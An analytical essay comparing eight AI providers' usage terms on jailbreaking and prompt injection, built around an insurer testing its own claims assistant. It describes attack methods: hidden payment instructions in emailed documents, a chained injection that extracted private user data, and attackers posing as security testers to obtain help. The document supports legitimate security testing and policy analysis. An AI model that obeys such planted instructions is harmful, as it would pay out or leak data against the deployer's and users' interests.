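# Usage bans on jailbreaking and prompt injection, and how they affect customers who test the AI systems they deploy

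## Who tests, who sets the rules, and what counts as an attack

In jailbreaking and prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes an AI system produce output or take actions that its makers or operators have tried to prevent. Companies that sell access to AI models commonly forbid their customers to try this. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both restrict attempts to get around the safeguards on their models. Safeguards are any measures meant to stop forbidden output or actions, including training, filters and account monitoring.

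The bans are meant to prevent misuse, but they also restrict legitimate security testing. A bank or insurer that builds a product on another company's model has good reason to attack that product before criminals do, and the terms restrict the attacks it needs to try. There are roughly three views on what the terms should say. Some people would keep the ban and have the provider approve tests on request. Others would give customers standing permission to test whatever they deploy. A third group wants a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of who has a contract with whom and what a test involves.

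### From the provider to the end user

The provider makes the model, or sells access to it, and sets the terms of use. A company can buy access directly through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through a reseller or a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company that builds the model into its own product or internal system is the deployer, and the person who uses the product is the end user. If someone types a question into the chat window on an insurer's website, the insurer is the deployer and that person is the end user, who may not know which company made the model.

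Providers pass their rules down this chain in a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. A policy is binding only once it is part of a contract, so developers write it into their terms of service or a model's copyright license. They enforce it by limiting a user's queries or closing the account. Klyman distinguishes these policies, which govern how people use a model, from the rules that developers build into the model through training and filters to control its behavior. A filter may block a jailbreak, and the developer may also close the user's account for breaking the policy.

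The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products. It explicitly covers businesses that use the API, customers who reach Claude models through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. Most of those end users will never have signed anything with Anthropic, so in practice the contracts place most of the responsibility on the deployer.

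AWS offers many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. Its terms page, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, lists AWS as the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models but Anthropic as the seller of Anthropic's models. A company that uses Claude through Bedrock therefore accepts Anthropic's commercial terms (version of 18 August 2025), which make the usage policy part of the contract for both the customer and its users. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account. If Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the policy, it may suspend the customer's access to the whole service, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. The customer must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims over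 breaches of the policy, and the usual damages cap of one year's fees does not apply to that duty.

Buying through a reseller changes little. Anthropic's terms for orders through the reseller Carahsoft give the customer the same permission, in the same words, to power products for its own customers and end users. In 2024, Klyman found it unclear how far private agreements between developers and their distribution partners alter the usage policies. But for Claude on Bedrock, the published terms apply the policy in full. Negotiated contracts may differ, since Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions case by case.

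The 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement similarly makes the customer responsible for what end users do through its application, and forbids the customer from letting them violate OpenAI's policies or bypass safety measures. OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks the agreement, without prior notice where reasonably necessary. A customer that breaches these restrictions can also face claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes. The agreement's overall cap on liability normally still applies.

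None of this means that a deployer needs permission to build. Under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires prior approval for platforms that pass direct access to its models on to others, but a firm that uses a model to power features of its own application does not need approval on that account. European law also ensures that the firm can find out what the rules are. As Klyman notes, the EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to firms that integrate the models into their own systems, although it does not oblige them to enforce those policies. (The Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider". It defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, so an insurer that runs an assistant it has built would normally count as both.)

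### Testing the model and testing the application

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American war-gamers used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency brought red teaming into computer security.

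Consent is unclear when a system has two owners. An insurer can agree to an attack on its own claims assistant, but it does not own the underlying model, and almost anything a tester types into the assistant also goes to that model. Majumdar and colleagues give a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing that typically takes place in controlled environments with the developer's collaboration. This definition fits a laboratory testing its own model much better than it fits a customer testing a product built on another company's model.

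That customer also has something different to test. In model testing, the tester sends inputs to the bare model and judges the outputs, which is enough to establish whether the model will write hate speech on request. In application testing, the tester sends inputs to the finished product, which includes a system prompt, the instructions that the deployer gives the model before any conversation begins. The application also retrieves documents and passes them to the model, and it gives the model tools to act with, such as a database search or a payment function. Permissions determine what those tools can reach.

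*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team sorts the products it attacks into "models" and "systems", which is much the same distinction. The paper reports that applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. A model that summarizes patient records can also do far more damage than the same model used as a creative writing assistant.

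One of their cases concerns an application that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which left it open to server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to reach internal resources and gain privileges within the system. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Prompting the model on its own would not have revealed the flaw, because the flaw was in the video software.

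For the same reason, the case is of limited use for judging usage policies, since a model provider has no obvious stake in whether its customers test their video software. The harder cases involve both the model and the surrounding software. In another Microsoft operation, the team used prompt injection to identify an application's internal functions, used a second injection to generate a script that ran them, and then executed the script to extract private user data. The model itself did not contain that data, but the team could not have reached it without the model.

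*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model or only the ordinary software fails to imitate them. Components that are safe individually can also combine into an unsafe system. The opposing view is that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own tests and rules, rather than a structure borrowed from computer security at a time of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. Their argument is the stronger one on what a deployer should test, because a deployer's customers use the whole application and never the model alone. The paper also notes that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they use proper controls. An insurer that cannot make its model immune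 to manipulation can still limit the payments the model can trigger, but it needs to know that the limit works under attack.

Such testing usually takes many messages. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes three typical components of automated red teaming: an attack model that produces hostile inputs, the target application that responds to them, and a judge model that evaluates the responses. Testers also repeat prompts because models do not always give the same answer to the same input. In one study of gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times. A thorough test may therefore send a large volume of hostile input through the deployer's account, which the provider is monitoring for abuse.

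### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Usually the safeguards are the provider's own, and the output is something the provider prohibits for everyone, such as help with a crime.

In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions to override those the deployer gave the model, so the rule under attack is the deployer's. For example, a shop's assistant that gives an unauthorized discount has broken the shop's instructions, but it may have produced nothing the provider would object to.

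In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document, email, web page or tool result that the model reads while working for someone else. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer emails a person whose AI assistant summarizes incoming mail, and the email contains a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The person using the assistant is the intended victim and has done nothing wrong.

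Both kinds of injection exploit the lack of a robust boundary in current language models between developers' instructions and untrusted content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and explains that developers join the two in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if such a boundary existed.

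People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" more loosely than the definitions suggest. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, covers direct and indirect prompt injection and, according to the OECD's summary, treats "misuse violations" as a separate category. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on a framework for security testing, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include instructions a user adds to override either the system prompt or the model's safety guidelines. Most people would call the second kind a jailbreak. If a usage policy names these attacks without defining them, it is unclear which inputs each term covers.

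### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a provider's model. The assistant chats with customers about their claims, reads the documents they email, and can issue small payments.

Anthropic classes decisions on insurance claims as high-risk and requires a qualified person to review them. Where the law permits, however, the assistant may pay a claim without review if the outcome is wholly favorable to the customer, which excludes a reduced or conditional payment. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in insurance without human review, but it is debatable whether a small payment is high-stakes. An insurer that builds on Claude will therefore be inclined to let the assistant pay small claims in full without review. A successful attack on that process would cost the insurer money directly.

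Both companies' commercial terms also leave the customer to evaluate whether the model's outputs are appropriate for the customer's purpose. If strangers will try to fool an insurer's assistant, the insurer probably can't do that evaluation without trying to fool the assistant first. The insurer's security team draws up a list of tests.

In one of them, a tester poses as an angry customer and tries to get the assistant to insult people under the insurer's name. This is a jailbreak if the provider has trained the model to refuse such language. Any weakness would be largely in the model, and the provider may well have looked for it already.

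Another tester logs in as an invented customer and tries to persuade the assistant to reveal the details of a different customer's claim. This is direct prompt injection, because the tester is trying to override the insurer's instruction to discuss only the affairs of the person the assistant is talking to. If the search tool's permissions limit it to the logged-in customer's records, the assistant has no other customer's details to reveal.

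In the remaining test, a tester emails a claim with an attached document that contains hidden instructions to pay, and the team watches whether a payment goes out. Nobody types anything hostile into the chat, and the insurer can direct the payment to its own account. Testing the model alone would not show whether the attack works, because the model has no mailbox and cannot make payments.

The insurer has consented to every test on this list, but each one sends hostile input to someone else's model under an account the provider can suspend. Which of these tests does the provider forbid, and should it forbid them?

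## What the current usage terms prohibit

Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies that make or host AI models forbid customers from bypassing the models' safeguards. The clauses are short, and none specifies whether a customer may attack its own product to test its safety. Whether the insurer may do so therefore depends on each company's wording, which varies considerably.

### Anthropic's exemption for security testing

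In the section "Do Not Abuse Our Platform" of its policy of 12 November 2026, Anthropic forbids users to intentionally bypass or interfere with restrictions or guardrails "established within our products". The listed methods include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", with jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The ban applies "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so a customer that first gets permission may run such tests.

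The policy exempts some security testing, but not from its ban on jailbreaking. The exemption is in the section on computer and network systems, which forbids, among other things, exploiting vulnerabilities and bypassing security controls without authorization. It covers security research and testing on systems that the user owns or operates, or whose owner has agreed to the work. It also covers work within a vulnerability disclosure policy or an authorized bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. An insurer that operates its own claims assistant seems to qualify, but the exemption opens with the words "This section does not prohibit", so it applies only to the bans in its own section, and the ban on jailbreaking is in a different one.

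As a result, a single test can be partly exempt and partly forbidden. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation that combined prompt injections with a script to extract private data. If the insurer did the same to an assistant built on Claude, the exemption would cover the attack on the insurer's own software but not the prompt injections that made it possible.

The policy's structure suggests that the jailbreaking ban applies even to owners testing their own systems, though the insurer could argue that Anthropic obviously accepts such testing and that the ban should be read accordingly. Anthropic writes its exemptions section by section. The surveillance section also has one, which mentions "authorized security research", but the platform abuse section has no such exemption and requires prior authorization instead. A deployer that wants to jailbreak Claude inside its own product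 should assume that it needs Anthropic's authorization.

The ban on prompt injection is less clear, because the policy mentions the technique only as a way of getting harmful outputs, a term it does not define. An unauthorized discount from a shop's AI assistant, for example, is hardly harmful in the sense used in the rest of the policy. But the policy introduces its examples with the word "including", so the ban is not limited to them. The general wording about restrictions "within our products" could still apply, depending on whether it means only the restrictions Anthropic has set or any that operate inside Claude, including a deployer's system prompt. The narrower reading is more natural in a section about abuse of Anthropic's platform, but the wording allows both.

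In the same policy, Anthropic tells customers who connect its models to physical equipment to assess risks such as prompt injection. That risk is hard to assess properly without attempting some prompt injections.

### "Unsolicited safety testing"

OpenAI's policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 has two entries on the subject, "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They are listed under a heading about protecting people, near entries on weapons development and gambling, and neither has a definition or an example. Both entries were already in a copy of the policy printed on 3 October 2025.

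The word "our" makes the ban on circumvention fairly narrow. A tester who gets the claims assistant to ignore the insurer's instructions has not necessarily circumvented a safeguard of OpenAI's. The ban on unsolicited testing is a bigger problem for the insurer, because OpenAI does not specify who has to request the testing. If only a request from OpenAI counts, the insurer needs one before it runs any safety tests on its assistant. If a request from the application's owner is enough, the insurer's security team may run the tests, and the ban applies to outsiders who probe systems uninvited.

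A reader would probably first assume the stricter meaning, since OpenAI wrote the rule to govern its own services. But under that meaning, the customer could hardly carry out the evaluation of outputs that OpenAI's own contract requires.

A later passage of the policy permits customers to use OpenAI's models for research, product development, and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only "within these boundaries". The passage is about OpenAI's restrictions on training other models on its outputs, so "these boundaries" most likely means those restrictions. If so, the sentence may only mean that evaluation does not count as forbidden training, in which case it would not permit the safety testing that OpenAI forbids earlier on the page. It is also unclear whether "model evaluation" means evaluating OpenAI's model or using it to grade a different one. The second meaning would fit naturally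 in a passage about training.

The permission reasonably supports ordinary quality checks, such as measuring how often the assistant misreads a claim form. Even if read generously, it would be a weak defense for a jailbreak, because one of the boundaries is a ban on circumventing safeguards to extract the model's protected reasoning.

OpenAI's contract with customers, the Services Agreement, contains a separate ban. The May 2025 version forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". It took effect on 31 May, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The clause contains no reference to intent or harm and no exception for testing. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, lists a later version of OpenAI's business terms dated 1 January 2026, so the wording in a customer's own contract may differ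 and is worth checking.

### Banned techniques and banned results

Some companies forbid particular techniques, and others forbid getting particular results from the model. The difference matters to deployers because their security tests often use a hostile technique to seek a harmless result.

SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, which offers the Grok models, bans the broadest list of techniques. Its policy of 14 August 2026 forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Adversarial prompting could describe almost everything a red team types, and the clause requires neither bad intent nor a harmful output. The policy lists all three techniques as examples of "detrimentally impacting the Service", so a customer would have a weak argument that a few test messages are allowed because they have no such impact.

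The *Usage Policy* of the developer Cohere, updated on 21 November 2024, also names jailbreaking and prompt injection, but as ways to "intentionally bypass restrictions of the Cohere Services". It also forbids activities that aim to interfere with "security, safety or technical features", without specifying whose. They are presumably Cohere's own, since the ban appears under a heading about abusing Cohere's services.

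Three other companies' terms put more weight on what the user gets the model to do. AWS's *Responsible AI Policy* (2025), dated 13 January 2025, forbids customers to intentionally circumvent safety filters or prompt models to act in a way that violates AWS's policies. Groq (2025), a cloud service for running AI models, uses nearly the same wording in its policy effective 15 October 2025. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, forbids circumventing safety filters and gives the example of "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". Under clauses like these, a tester who tricks a shop's assistant into granting a discount has a good defense, because a discount violates none of these companies' policies.

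Google's help page on enforcement weakens that defense somewhat, because it gives "prompt injections" as an example of an attempt to circumvent safety protections, whatever the injected instructions are. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the customer's use of its AI products or restrict the customer's whole Google account, though the customer can appeal.

The *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) of Mistral AI, a French developer, apply to customers who get its models through a cloud provider or reseller. Effective 28 May 2026, they prohibit bypassing security or moderation mechanisms and also "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing of the Mistral AI Products". Testing only the insurer's payment software would fall outside this ban, but a test that sends hostile input through the model is harder to separate from a test of Mistral's product.

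The Mistral AI usage policy of 5 May 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition*, forbids customers to "try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters". The version of 28 November 2025 had no clause on circumvention.

The word "try" matters because testers do not know in advance whether an attack will work. Mistral's ban on trying and Cohere's ban on activities that "aim to" interfere both apply to failed tests. Testers would be unwise to assume that Anthropic's terms exempt them. Its verb, "bypass", literally covers only attacks that succeed, but its own example is the act of instructing the model, whatever the model then does. Anthropic does state that running into one of its real-time blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation".

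### Two companies' rules at once

A deployer that rents a model through a cloud platform may have to comply with two of these policies. AWS applies its ban to third-party models as well as its own. If the insurer runs Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic's and AWS's clauses cover the same test, and neither policy has a provision recognizing permission from the other company. In a post on its public sector blog, AWS describes several layers of safeguards on Bedrock: the training each developer gives its model, the developer's own usage policy, and AWS's systems for detecting abuse. AWS lists Meta, Mistral and Cohere among the developers that maintain their own policies.

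AWS's general Service Terms used to contain a further ban on circumventing safety features in Bedrock. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Circumventing Model Safety Features* quotes the clause as it stood in May 2026, when it covered "any safety filters or mechanisms" in Bedrock or its models and did not mention intent. The same record notes its removal on 11 July 2026 and says this eliminates an important guardrail against adversarial use. That overstates the change, because the Responsible AI Policy supplements the Service Terms and still contains its own ban. The removal is a modest improvement for testers, since the remaining ban covers only intentional circumvention.

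AWS and Groq also require customers that use their services for consequential decisions to evaluate the risks and test appropriately. AWS's examples include decisions about access to credit and government benefits. They don't include insurance claims, but the list is only illustrative. This duty does not strictly contradict the ban, because a company can test a great deal with ordinary inputs. But if strangers will try to manipulate an assistant, tests with ordinary inputs would miss the risk that most needs testing.

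### Who can get permission

Groq's exception suits a deployer best. Customers that have adequate safeguards and need more flexibility "for lawful business or research purposes" may ask for one, and the insurer's testing clearly has a business purpose. Groq says that granting one exception does not oblige it to grant another.

SpaceXSI allows members of "an official Red Team" and anyone with its "official written consent" to circumvent safeguards. An earlier version of the policy, published when the company was called xAI, required only its "official blessing", so an employee's informal approval by email now carries less weight than it may have then. As in Anthropic's policy, the exception is in a different part of the policy from the ban on jailbreaking and adversarial prompting. Consent to circumvent safeguards presumably also covers the prompts used to do it, since allowing one without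 the other would make little sense, but a cautious customer would have the letter of consent name the techniques.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Its main example is national security work. An insurer can apply, but the process does not seem designed for routine product testing. Google may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Its policy does not say how to request one.

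Cohere is the only one of the eight with a heading for research exceptions. It allows research that it has specifically authorized or that its Responsible Disclosure Policy permits, and it gives an email address for safety research outside that policy. This is useful to academics, but an insurer checking its own assistant before release wants to know whether one product is safe to launch and may never publish anything, so its testing may not count as research.

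Neither AWS's policy nor Mistral's clause on testing mentions a way to get permission. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions*, which reproduces the same ban from Mistral's commercial terms as captured on 11 May 2026, summarizes it as a prohibition on testing "without authorization", but those words are not in the clause it quotes. Mistral could still agree to a test, as any party to a contract can, but the customer has no stated right to have a request considered.

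The eight sets of terms compare as follows.

| Company and date | Act forbidden | Whose safeguards | Intent or harmful output required? | Can the customer seek permission? | Research exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 Nov 2026 | Bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection | Those "within our products"; probably not the deployer's | Intent; the examples also involve harmful output | Yes, before the test | None for jailbreaking |
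| OpenAI, 20 Nov 2026 | Circumventing safeguards; unsolicited safety testing | OpenAI's | Neither | Case by case, for specific partners | Research and model evaluation, scope unclear |
| Google, 17 Dec 2024 | Circumventing abuse protections or safety filters | Google's and possibly others' | Neither, though the example involves a policy breach | Exceptions possible, no procedure given | Educational or scientific, at Google's discretion |
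| Cohere, 21 Nov 2024 | Interfering with safety features; jailbreaking; prompt injection | Presumably Cohere's | Intent | Yes | Yes, if authorized or within the disclosure policy |
| Groq, 15 Oct 2025 | Circumventing safety mechanisms; prompting models to violate policies | Groq's | Intent for circumvention, a policy breach for prompting | Yes, on request | Research is a ground for a request |
| AWS, 13 Jan 2025 | Circumventing safety filters; prompting models to violate policies | AWS's and probably the model developer's | Intent for circumvention, a policy breach for prompting | None stated | None stated |
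| Mistral AI, 28 May 2026 | Bypassing moderation; vulnerability, penetration or similar testing | Mistral's | Neither | None stated | None stated |
| SpaceXSI, 14 Aug 2026 | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, prompt injection | SpaceXSI's | Neither | Yes, written consent | Official red team only |

### The insurer's tests under three clauses

If the insurer has asked nobody for permission, the clauses of Anthropic, AWS and SpaceXSI apply quite differently to its three tests.

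| Test | Anthropic | AWS | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester provokes the assistant into insulting people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A tester tries to obtain another customer's claim details | Unclear | Allowed, if both customers are invented | Forbidden |
| A tester emails a document with a hidden instruction to pay | Unclear | Allowed, if the attack bypasses no safety filter | Forbidden |

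SpaceXSI's results follow from the wording of its clause, which names the techniques and sets no further condition. Anthropic's result for the insults also follows from the wording, if the model has been trained to refuse them. The tester is instructing the model to produce abuse, and Anthropic's policy separately forbids using its products to humiliate or harass people. The other five results depend on interpretation, and a lawyer could contest any of them.

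The insult test probably violates both parts of AWS's clause, because it tries to defeat the model's safety training and AWS's policies forbid harassment. The tester could fairly object that nobody is harassed when a colleague plays the customer, but the test would still be an attempt at circumvention.

The attempt to get another customer's details tries to break a rule that the insurer wrote. If both customers are fictitious, a successful attack exposes nobody's data and violates none of AWS's policies. If the details belong to a real person, the test may breach AWS's ban on violating privacy rights, and the insurer would also have to consider data protection law. Even with invented data, it is unclear whether Anthropic's clause prohibits the test, because the clause names prompt injection but connects it to harmful outputs, and disclosing invented data harms no one.

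The same reasoning applies to the hidden instruction, which sends the money to the insurer's own account. It is also unclear whether someone who plants a document is "instructing the model" at all. AWS's terms appear to allow this test, but some models have training or filters meant to make them ignore planted instructions. If AWS counts those as safety functionality, its terms forbid a document written to defeat them.

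An insurer that uses Claude through Bedrock has to comply with both Anthropic's and AWS's terms, so AWS's greater leniency does not help it much. OpenAI's terms produce the same pattern as Anthropic's, but for a different reason. The insults are forbidden if OpenAI trained the model to refuse them, and the other two tests depend on whether the insurer's own request makes them "solicited".

### What a negotiated contract can change

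A large insurer may not be on standard terms. In principle, it can negotiate written permission to test, which would change every "forbidden" and "unclear" in the table for that insurer. However, the published terms are fairly strict about what counts as such an agreement.

Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock (version of 18 August 2025, published by AWS) allow Anthropic to update them on 30 days' notice. Any other amendment must be in writing and signed by both sides. Failing to enforce a right does not waive it, so an insurer that has run jailbreaks for a year without complaint from Anthropic does not gain permission to continue. The "prior authorization" in the usage policy is separate from an amendment, and Anthropic specifies no form for it. A signed contract may not be necessary, but the insurer would want a record of who gave permission and for what.

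SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, updated on 27 October 2026, also require a signed amendment. Under these terms, the customer's own paperwork, including purchase orders and supplier onboarding forms, has no legal effect on the agreement. Large companies often put their security requirements in such documents. An insurer that added a right to test to one of them would not have gained that right, even if SpaceXSI had accepted the form.

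These terms also require each side to promptly notify the other of any suspected violation, so an insurer whose red team has used adversarial prompts without consent may be obliged to report itself. The cap on damages does not apply to breaches of the customer's duty to follow the usage policy. SpaceXSI normally has to give a customer at least two business days to fix a material breach before suspending it, except in urgent security cases or after repeated material violations. Mistral's terms for cloud and reseller customers likewise remove the limits on liability for breaches of the clause that bans testing. Mistral states there that it has no access to the customer's data, so it would probably not notice a test, but the insurer would still be in breach.

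Even the US government, a very large customer, gained only protection against sudden changes to the rule, not a general exemption from it. OpenAI's government agreement, published by Carahsoft, bans bypassing safety mitigations in the same words as the commercial version. The xAI agreement attaches the usage policy as an exhibit and permits only non-material updates to it. Commercial customers may be losing some of their protection against sudden changes. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, Mistral's customers could once object to any material update within 30 days and keep the old terms for up to a year, but a revision effective 25 September 2026 narrowed that right.

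Private contracts may be more permissive, but outsiders cannot count how many allow testing. A deployer negotiating one should make sure the permission names its testers and techniques and overrides the usage policy. The order of precedence between documents can matter. For example, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict.

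## The case for banning adversarial inputs unless the provider approves

All eight companies ban attacks on their safeguards, and most reserve the right to approve exceptions. This policy inconveniences honest testers, but providers have several reasons to want it, starting with how little they can see.

### Why a provider can't easily recognize a test

Suppose a member of the insurer's security team poses as a customer and tries to talk the claims assistant into paying for an accident that never happened. The next day, a fraudster tries the same thing in much the same words. Both messages reach the provider through the insurer's account and may look the same in the logs. The insurer can tell them apart because it employs the tester, but the provider has only the text to go on unless the insurer has told it what to expect. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about preventing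 violence, OpenAI concedes that its automated systems may flag conversations "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

Asking users what they are doing does not help much to tell testers from attackers, because attackers also claim to be testers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, partly by telling the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Google's threat intelligence team reported the same month that hackers had posed as security researchers, or as students in a hacking competition, to get help that Gemini would otherwise have refused to give.

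These attackers gave the model cover stories to get help breaking into other people's systems. By contrast, an insurer that attacks its own assistant has a contract, a billing history and a security team the provider can call. The reports are good evidence that someone needs to check claims of authorization, but they don't show that the check has to come before the test.

Even a thorough identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

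### Harm and proof of intent

Some outputs are dangerous no matter who asks for them. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more lethal, the explanation is now in the tester's files, and other people can reuse the technique that produced it. The risk is greatest when safeguards are all that separate a public model from a restricted one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block or limit its performance in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Someone who defeated those safeguards could get capabilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for people it has vetted.

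This is a strong argument for controlling attacks that seek dangerous knowledge, but a weak one for restricting most of the insurer's tests. If the assistant insults a colleague or sends a small payment to the insurer's own account, nobody learns anything that could hurt the public. The argument therefore supports banning particular results more than banning particular techniques.

A ban also makes suspensions easier to justify. If a policy prohibited only malicious jailbreaking, an attacker could claim to be testing, and the provider would have to show otherwise. Under a ban with exceptions for approved users, the provider only has to show that the user attacked a safeguard without permission, and it can check its own records for the permission. Anthropic's clause requires the bypass to be intentional, but this only means deliberate, so a tester with good motives can still break the rule.

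The benefit is smaller than it looks, because providers' terms also let them act on suspicion. Anthropic may suspend users if it suspects that they may have violated its policy. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. A provider could therefore permit testing in its terms and still freeze an account while it investigated. The ban matters more afterwards, when the customer explains that it was testing and asks for its account back.

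### How providers enforce the ban

Enforcement usually starts with software. Some safeguards immediately block an answer or pass the request to a different model. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company's safeguards redirect requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its flaws) from Fable to its Opus models. A tester may face no consequence beyond a blocked or redirected request.

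To find accounts that may be breaking its rules, OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognize copies of known files. Trained staff then review what these systems flag, considering the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

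OpenAI describes this process for violence in ChatGPT, but the same post lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses OpenAI may prohibit, so business customers can probably expect a similar process. Attention to patterns over time is a problem for red teams because automated tests send many hostile messages.

Anthropic can warn users or throttle (slow down) their access before suspending or terminating it. It does not commit to using these measures in order, so a customer can't count on a warning before a suspension.

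Safeguards block harmless requests often enough that Anthropic advertises its progress in reducing these mistakes. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than the previous ones. It did not give the number of such errors before or after the change, so readers can't tell how often the safeguards still block legitimate work.

A provider can flag a test even if the customer has asked it not to store data, because some classifiers examine a prompt while the provider's system is processing it, as OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* points out. But Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may make it easier to tell tests from attacks. Customers store the data in their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. An insurer that reviewed its own alerts would recognize its own red team. Anthropic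 planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026, so for now most customers still depend on a reviewer who doesn't know their testing schedule.

### Verified access to less restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that relax some safeguards for people they have vetted, but these programs do not give permission to jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. Defense Access is for defensive security work, such as analyzing malware, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is only for organizations and allows authorized penetration testing and the development of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Specialized Access covers critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews its applications with the US government.

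The insurer would want Red Team Access for its in-house red team. To get it, the insurer would need proof of a security program, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It would also have to name the team and its leader, and show the team's experience through certifications, public work or a redacted test report. Someone with authority over the systems would have to approve each test in advance. If the insurer relied on outside testers, the testing firm would have to apply itself and get separate approval for client work.

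Once approved, the team could use Claude to attack the software around the claims assistant. That could be very useful, but it wouldn't test the model itself. The program changes only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy "still applies in full", including the ban on unauthorized jailbreaking, so an approved team would have a hard time arguing that permission for "red teaming" implies permission to attack Claude inside its own product.

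The assistant itself could not use the relaxed safeguards either. Because customers can type instructions to it, Anthropic would class it as an unconstrained product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for those. The insurer would have to keep its customers' traffic in a separate workspace with the ordinary safeguards.

The insurer has little use for a more permissive model when it tests its assistant. It wants to attack the version its customers will use, with the normal safeguards on, and to know that it won't lose its account for doing so.

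Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists has the same limitation. It gives approved professionals access to a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* presents trusted access as the way to open up work such as virology and molecular design. At the time, Fable still passed requests for such work to Opus 5. A drug company might benefit greatly from the program, but it doesn't help an insurer that needs to test a chat assistant.

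OpenAI started its equivalent program for security work in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels of verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* invites individuals and organizations to apply. Approved users get more precise safeguards for defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test, and some also get a specialized model for penetration testing and red teaming. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, so approval does not lift the bans on unsolicited safety testing and circumvention. OpenAI also excludes all customer-facing products, whereas Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products that customers use but can't direct.

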